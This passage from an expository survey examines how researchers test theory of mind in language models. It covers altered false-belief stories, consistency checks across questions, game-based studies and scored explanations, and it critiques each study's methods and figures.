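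GPT-3.5's failure on the transparent-container story is harder to excuse in this way, because it still got the story wrong when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. It also failed a version in which the containers are opaque but the cat's tail sticks out of the box.

### How much one failure should count

Ullman argues that a failure on the transparent bag should outweigh a high average on the ordinary stories, even if such failures are a few odd cases in a run of successes. He supports this with an early form of the multiplication analogy that he later used with Hu and Sosa, in which a machine gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but that doesn't show it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. A general method would work on larger numbers too, so the failure suggests that the machine had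 memorised the easy answers.

This argument is right about averages, but the example also shows how it can go wrong. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they'd lose track of the intermediate results. A failure on a hard case is strong evidence of a missing method only if the case requires little besides that method. Ullman acknowledges part of this problem when he says that the failure with "on" might reflect trouble with theory of mind, with understanding the scene, with relations between objects, or with more than one of these.

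He also wants testers to start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people are quick to see minds where there are none. Even if a model passed every altered test, they would not have to change their view. If a motion detector sets off a recording that says "have a nice day", we can ignore it without being rude because we know what produced the words. Knowing what produced a model's answers can likewise justify doubting that it has theory of mind, as with the robot that passes the mirror test.

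Ullman declined to provide a large set of alterations or a program for generating them, because developers could use either to train their models. He apologised in a footnote for probably having already made later researchers' work harder.

### GPT-4 on the altered stories

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of altered stories. They wanted to know whether language models were succeeding in a similar way to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.

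They tested 15 models on six kinds of task: problems about two triangles and a circle that move around like characters in a film, questions about everyday social situations, ToMi's Sally-Anne stories, logic problems about what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen", faux pas stories, and the altered false-belief stories. Results varied widely. The best model scored 96% on the triangles and circle, while GPT-4 scored 27% on faux pas, less than it would have got by always giving the most common answer. Models tended to do better on older tests, either because newer tests are harder or because the older ones had had more time to get into training data.

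The altered set has 183 examples based on Kosinski's stories. It includes his originals, true-belief versions of the contents stories and up to four of Ullman's changes to each story. One researcher wrote the examples and another checked them.

On the original transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and also when the object was *on* them rather than *in* them. Each kind of story had only about 15 examples on average, but a model that guessed would get roughly half right. GPT-4 seems to have kept giving the answer to the unaltered story, although some errors may have been replies such as "both", which it sometimes gave.

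GPT-4 could use the character's knowledge when the story stated how she got it, as when she heard about the move. It failed when the reader had to infer that she could see the object. These results do not fit a model that simply recites the Sally-Anne ending, which would have failed in both cases.

An older model, text-davinci-002, had done better on some of the alterations, scoring 71.4% with "on" and 66.7% with transparent containers. Shapira and colleagues describe a gradual decline in later models, but those models had not necessarily lost an ability. In all of the altered transfer stories, the right answer is the object's actual location. A model that always named the actual location, like a three-year-old with the Maxi story, would score 100% on the alterations and 0% on the originals. The later models may have improved on the originals by favouring the object's previous location, which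 would have lowered their scores on the alterations. A tester should therefore give credit only when a model gets both the original and its altered version right. Shapira and colleagues similarly recommend pairing an easy question with a hard one.

They also compared Kosinski's original stories with 30 ToMi stories that they had rewritten in the same sentence-completion format. GPT-4 scored 87% on the originals and 52% on the ToMi stories, even without the second-order questions. The researchers suggest the models were recognising the familiar Sally-Anne pattern. This is weaker evidence than the results from the altered stories, because ToMi differs from Kosinski's set in many ways at once and has errors in its answer key.

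Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models had some theory-of-mind ability, but that it was not robust and the models relied on shallow heuristics, rules of thumb that work only because of how the test stories usually go. The researchers suggest two reasons why a model might learn such rules. First, people rarely write down the obvious, and a story in which the character simply knows the truth is dull, so training text may favour surprising continuations. Second, training a model to be helpful may lead it to assume that every detail in a prompt matters, including a label that nobody needs to read.

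They go further and say that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That standard is too strict, because many adults would not meet it.

### A hard drive with a confusing label

Their second reason also counts against some of the test items. Hu and colleagues discuss one of Shapira and colleagues' items, in which a hard drive contains audio files. The story says, "Yet, confusingly, its label clearly states 'video files'". A newly hired engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and to ignore the label. She then reads the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss.

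That answer is sensible, but the words "yet" and "confusingly" lead the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. A writer presumably has a reason for including each sentence, so a reader may take a prominent label as a hint, whereas children watching the scene with dolls have no narrator choosing what to mention. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story that adds that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in a transparent bag. Anyone watching would take this for granted, but stating it suggests that Sam has only the label to rely on.

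People pick up these hints too, but they may be better at ignoring them, particularly if they know they are taking a test. A model trained to be cooperative may instead act on them. It could therefore get the hard-drive story wrong by reading too much into the wording, even if it can infer why the engineer would believe her boss. This explanation works less well when the only change is from "in" to "on", which adds no loaded words.

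### Which changes hurt most

Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared ten kinds of change. They wrote seven base stories and altered each one in every way that made sense for its plot, for a total of 68 stories including the originals. Each story has 16 versions that follow Kosinski's pattern, which makes 1,088 questions. Five of the ten changes came from Ullman. The new ones included irrelevant details, an informant whom the character distrusts, and objects that change by themselves. In an example of the last kind, Charlie buys an opaque box of green mangoes, which turn red after a few days. Charlie does not know that mangoes ripen, and so should still believe they are green.

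The table shows how many individual questions four open-weight models got right on the unaltered stories and on four kinds of altered story.

| Stories | Llama 2 (70B) | Vicuna (33B) | Mixtral (8x7B) | Yi (34B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Irrelevant details added | 78% | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Transparent container | 73% | 54% | 71% | 73% |
| "On" for "in" | 68% | 51% | 50% | 70% |
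| Automatic change | 54% | 39% | 49% | 46% |

Automatic changes reduced all four models' performance the most. Nickel and colleagues think this is because the model has to take several steps. It has to work out what the character assumes about how the world changes, realise that the character will apply this assumption, and then apply it as the character would. Changing "in" to "on" had the second-largest effect, and Mixtral's performance dropped the most. Irrelevant details made almost no difference, so the extra length of an altered story is unlikely to explain the other drops.

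Transparent containers barely lowered the scores of three of the models, which seems to contradict what Shapira and colleagues found with GPT-4. But the two studies are hard to compare. Nickel and colleagues' figures cover all 16 versions of each story, including questions about plain facts, many of which the models could answer correctly without considering anyone's beliefs. The researchers also told the models that characters do not automatically see objects unless the story says so. A model that took this literally would have had some reason to ignore a container's transparency.

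A more basic problem is that an alteration can show that a model relied on a shortcut only if the model passes the original story, and these models mostly did not. Yi got all 16 versions right for one of the seven unaltered stories, and the other three models did so for none. Counting each model's attempt at each story, altered or unaltered, as one case, the four models got every version right in seven of 272 cases. Nickel and colleagues say that these low scores make it hard to judge how much each change matters, and they recommend testing larger models. Their ranking is best read as a list of changes worth trying on a model that can already solve the unaltered stories.

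### From a transparent container to a belief

Hu and colleagues object more broadly that even a well-worded alteration can add demands that have nothing to do with belief. To answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a reader has to know what "transparent" means and connect it to what Sam is doing. Someone who did not know the word would fail even if they understood beliefs. Psychologists have run into this problem with children, who sometimes pass a simplified false-belief task at an age when they fail the standard one. Ullman is one of the three who raise this objection, so it partly revises his own argument.

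Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested whether models fail because they miss a particular step. They spelled out the steps in the story one at a time, since stating a missed step should help. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and reads the label. She is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times.

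| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
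| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Saying that anyone could see into the container did not raise scores, so the models probably did not fail because they didn't know what "transparent" means, although Pi and colleagues do not rule this out completely. Scores rose only when the story said something about Anna. Stating that she looked at the container doubled GPT-4's score to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

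Pi and colleagues later added the versions about recognising the label and visualising the contents to rule out other explanations. By then OpenAI had withdrawn that version of GPT-3.5, so they could test only GPT-4. The sentence about recognising the label is almost identical to the one about recognising the contents, and it puts the same distance between the label and the question. GPT-4 scored only 27% with it, so distance from the label explains little of the improvement. The sentence about visualising tests whether any mention of Anna's mind would be enough to produce the improvement. It accounts for about half of the rise from 20% to 90%, so part of the gain probably came from drawing attention to Anna's thoughts or to what was inside the container.

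Kosinski's controls support this. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Pi and colleagues also used, solved 90% of his contents tasks, each of which includes a story in which the character opens the container and looks inside. The model could evidently infer the right belief when told that the character had looked inside. Much of the trouble was in inferring from the container's transparency that she had seen what was in it.

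The objection is difficult to assess because this step may itself be part of theory of mind. Knowing that light passes through clear plastic is physics, and failing to apply it would be little evidence about a model's understanding of minds. But realising that someone who looks at a clear container will know what is in it means attributing knowledge to a person, which Pi and colleagues call arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The children in Fabricius's studies would presumably get the transparent bag right, since they appear to follow a rule that people know what they can see, even though on his account they do not yet understand belief. So the added demand in this story is at least partly a theory-of-mind demand. GPT-4 had trouble inferring from the scene what Anna knew, and much less trouble using that knowledge once the story stated it.

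Pi and colleagues also think their results are evidence against pure pattern matching, because GPT-4 did much better even though the sentences they added made the stories no more like Kosinski's originals. They conclude that the models were doing something more sophisticated than matching patterns but less robust than human theory of mind. That is reasonable, though "recognises what is inside" comes very close to stating what Anna believes.

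### Did models fall further than people?

Ullman called his changes "trivial alterations" because he assumed that people would have no difficulty with them, but he did not test anyone. When Strachan and colleagues tested both people and GPT models, the models again did poorly, but people also failed half of the alterations. They point out that several of the changes involve the physical properties of objects. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model or person who fails is answering as if the story were the familiar version or has overlooked that people can see into a transparent container.

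Hu and colleagues say in a footnote that models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. They leave open whether to emphasize this gap or the fact that neither people nor models were perfect. The gap is more relevant to whether models use shortcuts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people fall from 95% on the original stories to 75% on the altered ones, and a model falls from 95% to 20%. If the added demands are equally hard for both, they explain 20 points of the model's fall and leave 55 unexplained. But the demands may be harder for a model that learned only from text. People have looked through thousands of windows and jars, but they seldom write that someone could see through a jar. Some of the 55 points could therefore reflect weak knowledge of physical scenes.

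Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the comparison between models and people. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes can still cause them to make mistakes. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, from November 2026, also reports that performance drops sharply under small variations. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether this distinguishes models from people, since adults sometimes fail too.

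Better-designed alterations could narrow the disagreement. Hu and colleagues recommend that testers state what a story demands besides theory of mind, add controls for those demands, and measure how well people do instead of assuming they will succeed. In the transparent-bag story, a tester could ask separately whether someone standing in front of the bag can see the popcorn. If a model answers yes but still predicts that Sam will think the bag holds chocolate, its error is closer to a failure of theory of mind than the same error from a model that answers no.

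How hard the stories should be also depends on what the test is for. A developer whose product could harm people emotionally or physically may want a model to be right about people's beliefs however complicated the situation. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can attribute beliefs at all needs stories that demand as little else as possible.

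## Checking a model's beliefs, predictions and actions against each other

Testers can also leave a story as it is and ask more questions about it. If a model answers that Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, it should also predict that she will look there and say that she doesn't know the marble was moved. Cross-question consistency means that a model's answers to different questions about one situation can all be true together. A model can answer all of these questions by working out what Sally knows, but it is likely to contradict itself if it has learned a separate pattern for each kind of question.

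Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model mistakenly assumes that Sally watched Anne move the marble, its answers will be consistent if it says that Sally thinks the marble is in the box, will look there and knows Anne moved it. A tester can therefore look for contradictions without an answer key, which helps when the key has errors. But most tests mark each answer right or wrong and count how often a model gets a whole group right, so their scores don't separate inconsistency from inaccuracy.

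### Six questions about one dog

Kim and colleagues built their 2023 conversation test, FANToM, from such groups. It has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. In the conversation that Kailey leaves to get coffee, the six questions all depend on who was present when the breed of Linda's dog came up. Two ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once in free text and once with two options. Two ask for lists, one of everyone who can answer "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" and the other of everyone who knows that Linda has a golden retriever. The last two replace the lists with yes-or-no questions about each character in turn.

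The table shows how often people and models answered every question in a group correctly. It leaves out the free-text question, which people did not answer. The prompts for all the models except Flan-T5 XL included the instruction "let's think step by step".

| Test-taker | Whole group right |
|---|---|
| People | 87.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on other conversations from the test | 53.7% |
| GPT-4, in June 2023 | 26.6% |
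| GPT-4, in October 2023 | 14.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.4% |

These models are old, and newer ones do better. All-or-nothing scoring also makes GPT-4 look worse than its individual answers do, as with Kosinski's tasks. On the two sets of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 scored 86 and 90 out of 100 in June without step-by-step instructions. A model that got each of five question types right 77% of the time would get all five right only 27% of the time if its errors were unrelated.

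Unrelated errors are still a bad sign. A model that either followed the conversation or lost track of it would make its errors in the same groups, and would get far more than 27% of the groups completely right. Flan-T5 XL has the same problem. After training, it did about as well as people on the separate question types, but much worse on whole groups.

Kim and colleagues also measured consistency more directly, by checking whether a model's list answers and yes-or-no answers agreed about each character. Step-by-step instructions raised agreement from 67% to 73% of characters for GPT-4 in June, but lowered it from 43% to 24% for Llama 2. Some contradictions depended on the question's format. When making lists, models more often included people who did not know something than left out people who did. They were more likely to deny that someone knew something when answering yes-or-no questions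 than when making lists.

The human score is based on only 32 groups of questions, answered by computer science students. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask them the yes-or-no questions, whose answers were already clear from the students' lists. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the models, but it can't explain a gap of 60 points.

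### From seeing to acting, and back

The questions about Linda's dog all concern knowledge. Beliefs also lead to actions, so a tester can check whether a model understands the connection in both directions. BigToM, the 2023 set of stories written by GPT-4, does this. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, who introduced it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, started from a simple causal chain in which what people see affects what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together determine what they do.

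In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. The model may have to say what Noor believes is in the pitcher, or what she will do next. A harder version describes what Noor does but leaves out whether she saw the swap. If she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, she presumably still believes it is oat milk, but if she goes back to the fridge for oat milk, she must have noticed the swap.

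Gandhi and colleagues gave a model credit for a false-belief story only if it also passed the matching true-belief control. The table shows GPT-4's scores when the prompt included no worked example and the stories did not state Noor's initial belief.

| What GPT-4 had to infer | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from what Noor saw | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Action, from what Noor saw | 98% | 81% | 79% |
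| Belief, from Noor's action | 86% | 53% | 40% |

The last row shows that in most stories, Noor's action made no difference to the belief that GPT-4 attributed to her, although GPT-4 could usually predict the action from what she had seen. GPT-4 got both versions right in 40% of the stories and, by subtraction, both wrong in 1%, which leaves 59% where it got exactly one right. Since the two versions have opposite answers and there were only two options, GPT-4 must have named the same belief for both actions in that 59%.

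A worked example raised the joint score to 98% for predicting actions but only to 53% for inferring beliefs from actions. People also found inferring beliefs harder, scoring 82% on the true-belief versions and 72% on the false-belief ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned the truth. GPT-4 wrote the stories it was tested on, but it scored similarly on stories written by Claude 2, so familiarity with its own stories probably does not explain the results.

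*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests a longer chain, from a mental state to an action and then to a judgment of that action. It uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The later version of the paper also tests GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

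| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on every question. GPT-5 almost always answered that the character was unaware, but it predicted the wrong behaviour in more than a third of the stories. So in at least 34% of the stories, it answered that the character didn't know about something and also predicted that she would act on it. These answers contradict each other, because Mary can't report mould she doesn't know about.

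The judgments are harder to interpret. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew, or it can mean a good idea given the facts. Buying mouldy chips can be reasonable only in the first sense. A model that used the second sense would score close to zero without contradicting its other answers about Mary. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions, which suggests that people mostly take "reasonable" in the first sense.

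They also put the model's own answer about awareness into the prompt for the later questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o's rose to 83% on behaviour but only 42% on judgment. These models could use the fact that Mary was unaware when the prompt stated it, but often did not use it otherwise. The reminder may also have hinted at which sense of "reasonable" the question intended. General instructions to think step by step helped less. In a story about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because a venomous snake was hidden inside, even though the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

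The near-perfect awareness scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Every story is about someone who lacks the key information, so the right answer is always that the person is unaware, and there are no true-belief controls. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 92% on awareness, while the version with 3 billion scored 62%. The smaller model more likely had a bias towards "no" than a better understanding of the characters. For the strongest models, the gap between awareness and behaviour scores could therefore be partly because the awareness question is easier.

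### Writing out every belief

A tester can ask a model to list all the beliefs in a story instead of asking about one at a time. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) gave models 895 short stories and asked them to list the facts of each story, then what each character believes about those facts and about the other characters' beliefs. In a separate task, models received a ready-made list of beliefs and labelled each one in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came by it, and whether it is private or shared. The full set has 22,343 facts and beliefs.

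Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at writing the lists, with an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. F1 combines how much of the reference list the model recovered with how much of its own list matched the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at labelling, with 86% of labels right. Models recovered plain facts more reliably than characters' beliefs. When labelling, they had particular trouble identifying who had access to a piece of information, and no model scored above 75% on this.

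Bawatneh and colleagues compared the lists with the models' answers to ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, came second at writing lists but last of nine models at answering questions, with 54%. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a belief that a character could not have had, because the character was absent when the event happened.

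A low F1 score does not necessarily mean that a model contradicts itself, because a model also loses points for leaving a belief out. The reference lists, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also imperfect. On 21 stories for which people had written their own lists, Claude's scored only 73 against them. GPT-5 judged whether two differently worded beliefs matched. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking hardly changed. GPT-5 agreed with human decisions more often (88% against 76%), so its scores are probably more accurate, but Gemini's score of 61.6 is still not the share of beliefs it understood.

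Bawatneh and colleagues go too far when they describe the lists as making a model's representation of mental states open to inspection, because a list is just more text that the model produces on request. A model might answer a question about Bob without using anything like the list it writes about him. The comparison can still show that two outputs conflict.

### Apples, oranges and film screenings

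All of these tests use stories that people or models wrote one by one. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, instead used a situation simple enough to test every possible case. They tested whether GPT-4o meets the strongest of the standards that Hu and colleagues distinguished, a theory of how mental states cause behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues argue that such a theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply to situations that look different, and support inferences from mental states to behaviour and from behaviour to mental states.

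In ContainerWorld, a character such as Jason starts in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, so there are nine possible arrangements. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about the contents of each container, which gives nine possible pairs of beliefs. He likes only apples, only oranges or both. This makes 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

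For each combination, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". They compared these with the predictions of a set of rules that accounts for what Jason wants, what he believes and how far he must walk, and with simpler rules that ignore one or more of these. GPT-4o's probabilities matched the predictions of the full rules most closely.

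This is less impressive than it sounds, because the right answer is usually the box. Jason should cross the room only if he believes that the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. That is true of four of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, and the actual contents make no difference, since he can't see them. A program that ignored Jason's beliefs and desires and always answered "box" would therefore match the full rules 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed better with the full rules than with this always-box rule, so it did sometimes correctly send Jason to the basket.

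Muchovej and colleagues then rewrote the situation as MovieWorld. The character is at a foreign film festival and does not speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each could be an action film, a romance or both. The early screening matches the nearby box and the late one matches the distant basket, so every combination in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

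If GPT-4o applied one theory to both worlds, its probabilities in ContainerWorld should predict those in MovieWorld. The researchers checked this for predictions of Jason's actions and for inferences from an action to his beliefs, his desires, or both together.

| What GPT-4o predicted or inferred | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Beliefs | .78 | .68 to .85 |
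| Beliefs and desires together | .39 | .20 to .57 |
| Desires | .18 | .09 to .27 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that answers in the two worlds matched perfectly, and 0 would mean that answers in one world did not help predict answers in the other. Only the beliefs come reasonably close to 1. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds that covers both situations.

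The two worlds are not quite as equivalent as the design assumes. Waiting 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so GPT-4o could sensibly predict that someone would cross a room for an apple but not wait for a romance. Also, for five of the nine pairs of beliefs, Jason opens the box under the rules regardless of what he likes, so opening it reveals nothing about his desires. A model must then base its answer on what people generally like, and it may reasonably expect more people to dislike romance films than to dislike apples. These differences would lower the correlations even for a reasoner with a single theory. They probably can't explain a correlation as low as .18, but nobody knows how people would score, because Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with rules.

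### Running a prediction backwards

A stricter test stays within one world and checks whether a model's predictions about actions are consistent with its inferences about mental states. For this test, Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given its effect. The probability of a mental state given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given that mental state, multiplied by the probability of the mental state before the action was observed.

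Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. With made-up numbers, a model might give "basket" a probability of 0.9 if he likes only apples and 0.1 if he likes only oranges. Suppose also that these two desires are equally likely beforehand and are the only possibilities. Jason then walks to the basket. The probability that he likes only apples should be

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

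If the model answers 0.5 when asked directly, its inference is inconsistent with its own predictions. The test does not require 0.9 and 0.1 to be sensible predictions, so it can catch an inconsistency even in a model whose predictions about people are nothing like ours.

The result depends on the starting probabilities. If the model had assumed that one person in ten likes only apples, the same calculation would give 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, and its answer would be consistent. A tester who assumes equal probabilities can mistake an unusual starting assumption for a contradiction.

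Muchovej and colleagues therefore added a more lenient check. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and tested whether it predicted that same action. Any mental state that led to the right action counted, however unlikely it was. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect consistency on both checks, in both worlds.

GPT-4o's imperfect score does not establish the researchers' conclusion that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated". Some of the cases may also have no good answer. For example, if Jason believes that the box beside him holds both fruits, no desire would explain why he walks to the basket. If such cases counted, even the full rules could not get a perfect score on the lenient check.

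The researchers also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024, and it did not write a chain of thought. They expect other language models to perform similarly. The method will stay useful longer than the result, since a tester could run all 243 combinations on a current model, ideally with distances and preferences that make the basket the right answer about half the time.

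### Predictions and choices in a game

Games let researchers compare what a model predicts with what it does. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play 150 rounds of an inspection game. The player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program, chose whether to inspect. The employee earned 50 for working when the employer inspected or for shirking when it did not, and otherwise earned nothing. The program adapted to the employee's choices and accounted for how the employee might be reacting to its own.

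Normally the models only had to choose, but in another condition they first had to predict the employer's move. GPT-5 played only the normal version because it already reasons before it answers.

| Player | Average payoff, choice only | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
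| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| People | 27 | – | – |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. But an employee who tossed a coin every round would earn 25 points on average, whatever the employer did. The best players scored only two or three points more than that, so scores in this game barely distinguish players who predict their opponent well from players who are merely unpredictable.

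Gemini gained eight points from making predictions, even though the predictions were less accurate than guesses. Making predictions probably helped by breaking a habit of shirking. Without predictions, DeepSeek worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, so the employer could easily catch them shirking. With predictions, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds. Even with predictions, Gemini earned less than a player who tossed a coin, so its gain seems to come from being exploited less and is not evidence that it had begun to understand the employer.

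Judging by the payoffs, Gemini's predictions may well have determined its choices, even though the predictions were poor. A player that always makes the best reply to its prediction wins exactly when the prediction is right. Gemini's payoff of 22.4 corresponds to winning 45% of rounds, DeepSeek's 25.1 to 50%, and GPT-4.1's 27.8 to 56%. These win rates are below, at and above chance respectively, as was the accuracy of the models' predictions.

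It is unclear whether the models themselves made that connection, because Sohail and colleagues describe the condition in two ways. In one, the model predicts and then chooses; in the other, it only predicts, and the matching choice follows automatically. If the second description is right, the predictions and choices had to agree, so their agreement is no evidence about how the model decides. If the first is right, a prediction could have produced the choice, which a researcher could test by replacing the prediction with its opposite and seeing whether the choice changes. Under either description, the results don't show why a model chose as it did when it wasn't asked for a prediction.

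In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 clearly outplayed people. Each opponent was a program that reasoned to a fixed depth. The simplest followed simple patterns, the next tried to anticipate the player, and the most sophisticated tried to anticipate a player who was anticipating it. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. Asking DeepSeek for predictions made no significant difference to its overall payoff in this game, so the benefit in the inspection game does not always carry over to other games.

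The contest somewhat favoured GPT-5, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had three seconds per choice and had to rely on memory. The opponents were also programs that behaved in regular ways, which a player can exploit without attributing any thoughts to them. To address this, Sohail and colleagues fitted formulas to the players' choices. In the inspection game, the formula that best fitted both people and GPT-5 assumes that the player reasons about what the opponent expects. However, that formula predicted that GPT-5 would switch between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, and GPT-5 actually switched in 53%.

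### Producing a belief instead of reporting it

A player in these games can win without ever saying what the opponent believes. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), a model's goal was to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around, rather than persuading them in conversation. To make Sally wrongly believe that her marble is in the basket, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it to the box. Harder tasks involved beliefs about another character's beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

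Six models each attempted 600 tasks, made up of 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital or a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues also gave 15 tasks each to 40 people, admitting only those who had passed two simple tasks of the same kind. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks and was the only model to do better than people, whose results were similar to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. People's success rates varied less between settings than the models' did. Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which the researchers consider a good sign because deception mostly requires false beliefs.

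For each set of goals, Slater and colleagues also generated a story in which those goals come true, and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered all the questions correctly. The table compares the four stronger models' results on the two versions of the 440 false-belief tasks, as percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions passed | Goals achieved | Goals achieved where questions passed | Goals achieved where questions failed |
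|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

The four models had similar scores on the questions, with GPT-5 last, but GPT-5 was far ahead when the models had to act. Its success on a task also had little to do with whether it could answer the questions about that task. It achieved the goals in 73% of the cases where it had failed the questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better equipped for tasks presented as actions because developers increasingly train them to act as agents.

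GPT-5 did not necessarily contradict itself in those cases. The questions are about a story the researchers' program generated, while a model that acts can choose its own way to the same goal, perhaps with fewer moves to keep track of. A tester could check whether GPT-5 understands what it has done by asking it the questions about the events it caused.

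## Scoring answers together with their explanations

Asking "why?" after an answer makes a test harder to pass by luck. Anyone who guesses where Sally will look has an even chance of being right, but it is much harder to guess that she will look in the basket because she did not see Anne move the marble.

### White lies and double bluffs

The Strange Stories, which Francesca Happé introduced in 1994, rely heavily on this question. In each story a character says or does something odd, and the test-taker has to explain it. Psychologists wanted a harder test because many people who struggle socially can pass the simple ones. *Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues, 2009) reports a pilot study in which 96% of the autistic adults passed the Sally-Anne test, as did everyone in the comparison group.

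White and colleagues published the stories with a guide for scoring each explanation from 0 to 2. In one story, Peter thinks his aunt's new hat is ugly but tells her it is very nice. In another, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks him where his side has hidden its tanks. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully tells them the tanks are in the mountains.

| Points | Why does Peter praise the hat? | Why does the soldier tell the truth? |
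|---|---|---|
| 2 | To spare his aunt's feelings | He expects them not to believe him and to look elsewhere |
| 1 | He's a nice boy, or he's lying | To save his army's tanks |
| 0 | He likes the hat | He was scared |

The one-point answers are true but incomplete. The soldier does want to save the tanks, but that alone doesn't explain why he would reveal where they are. For two points, the test-taker has to consider what the soldier thinks his captors will believe.

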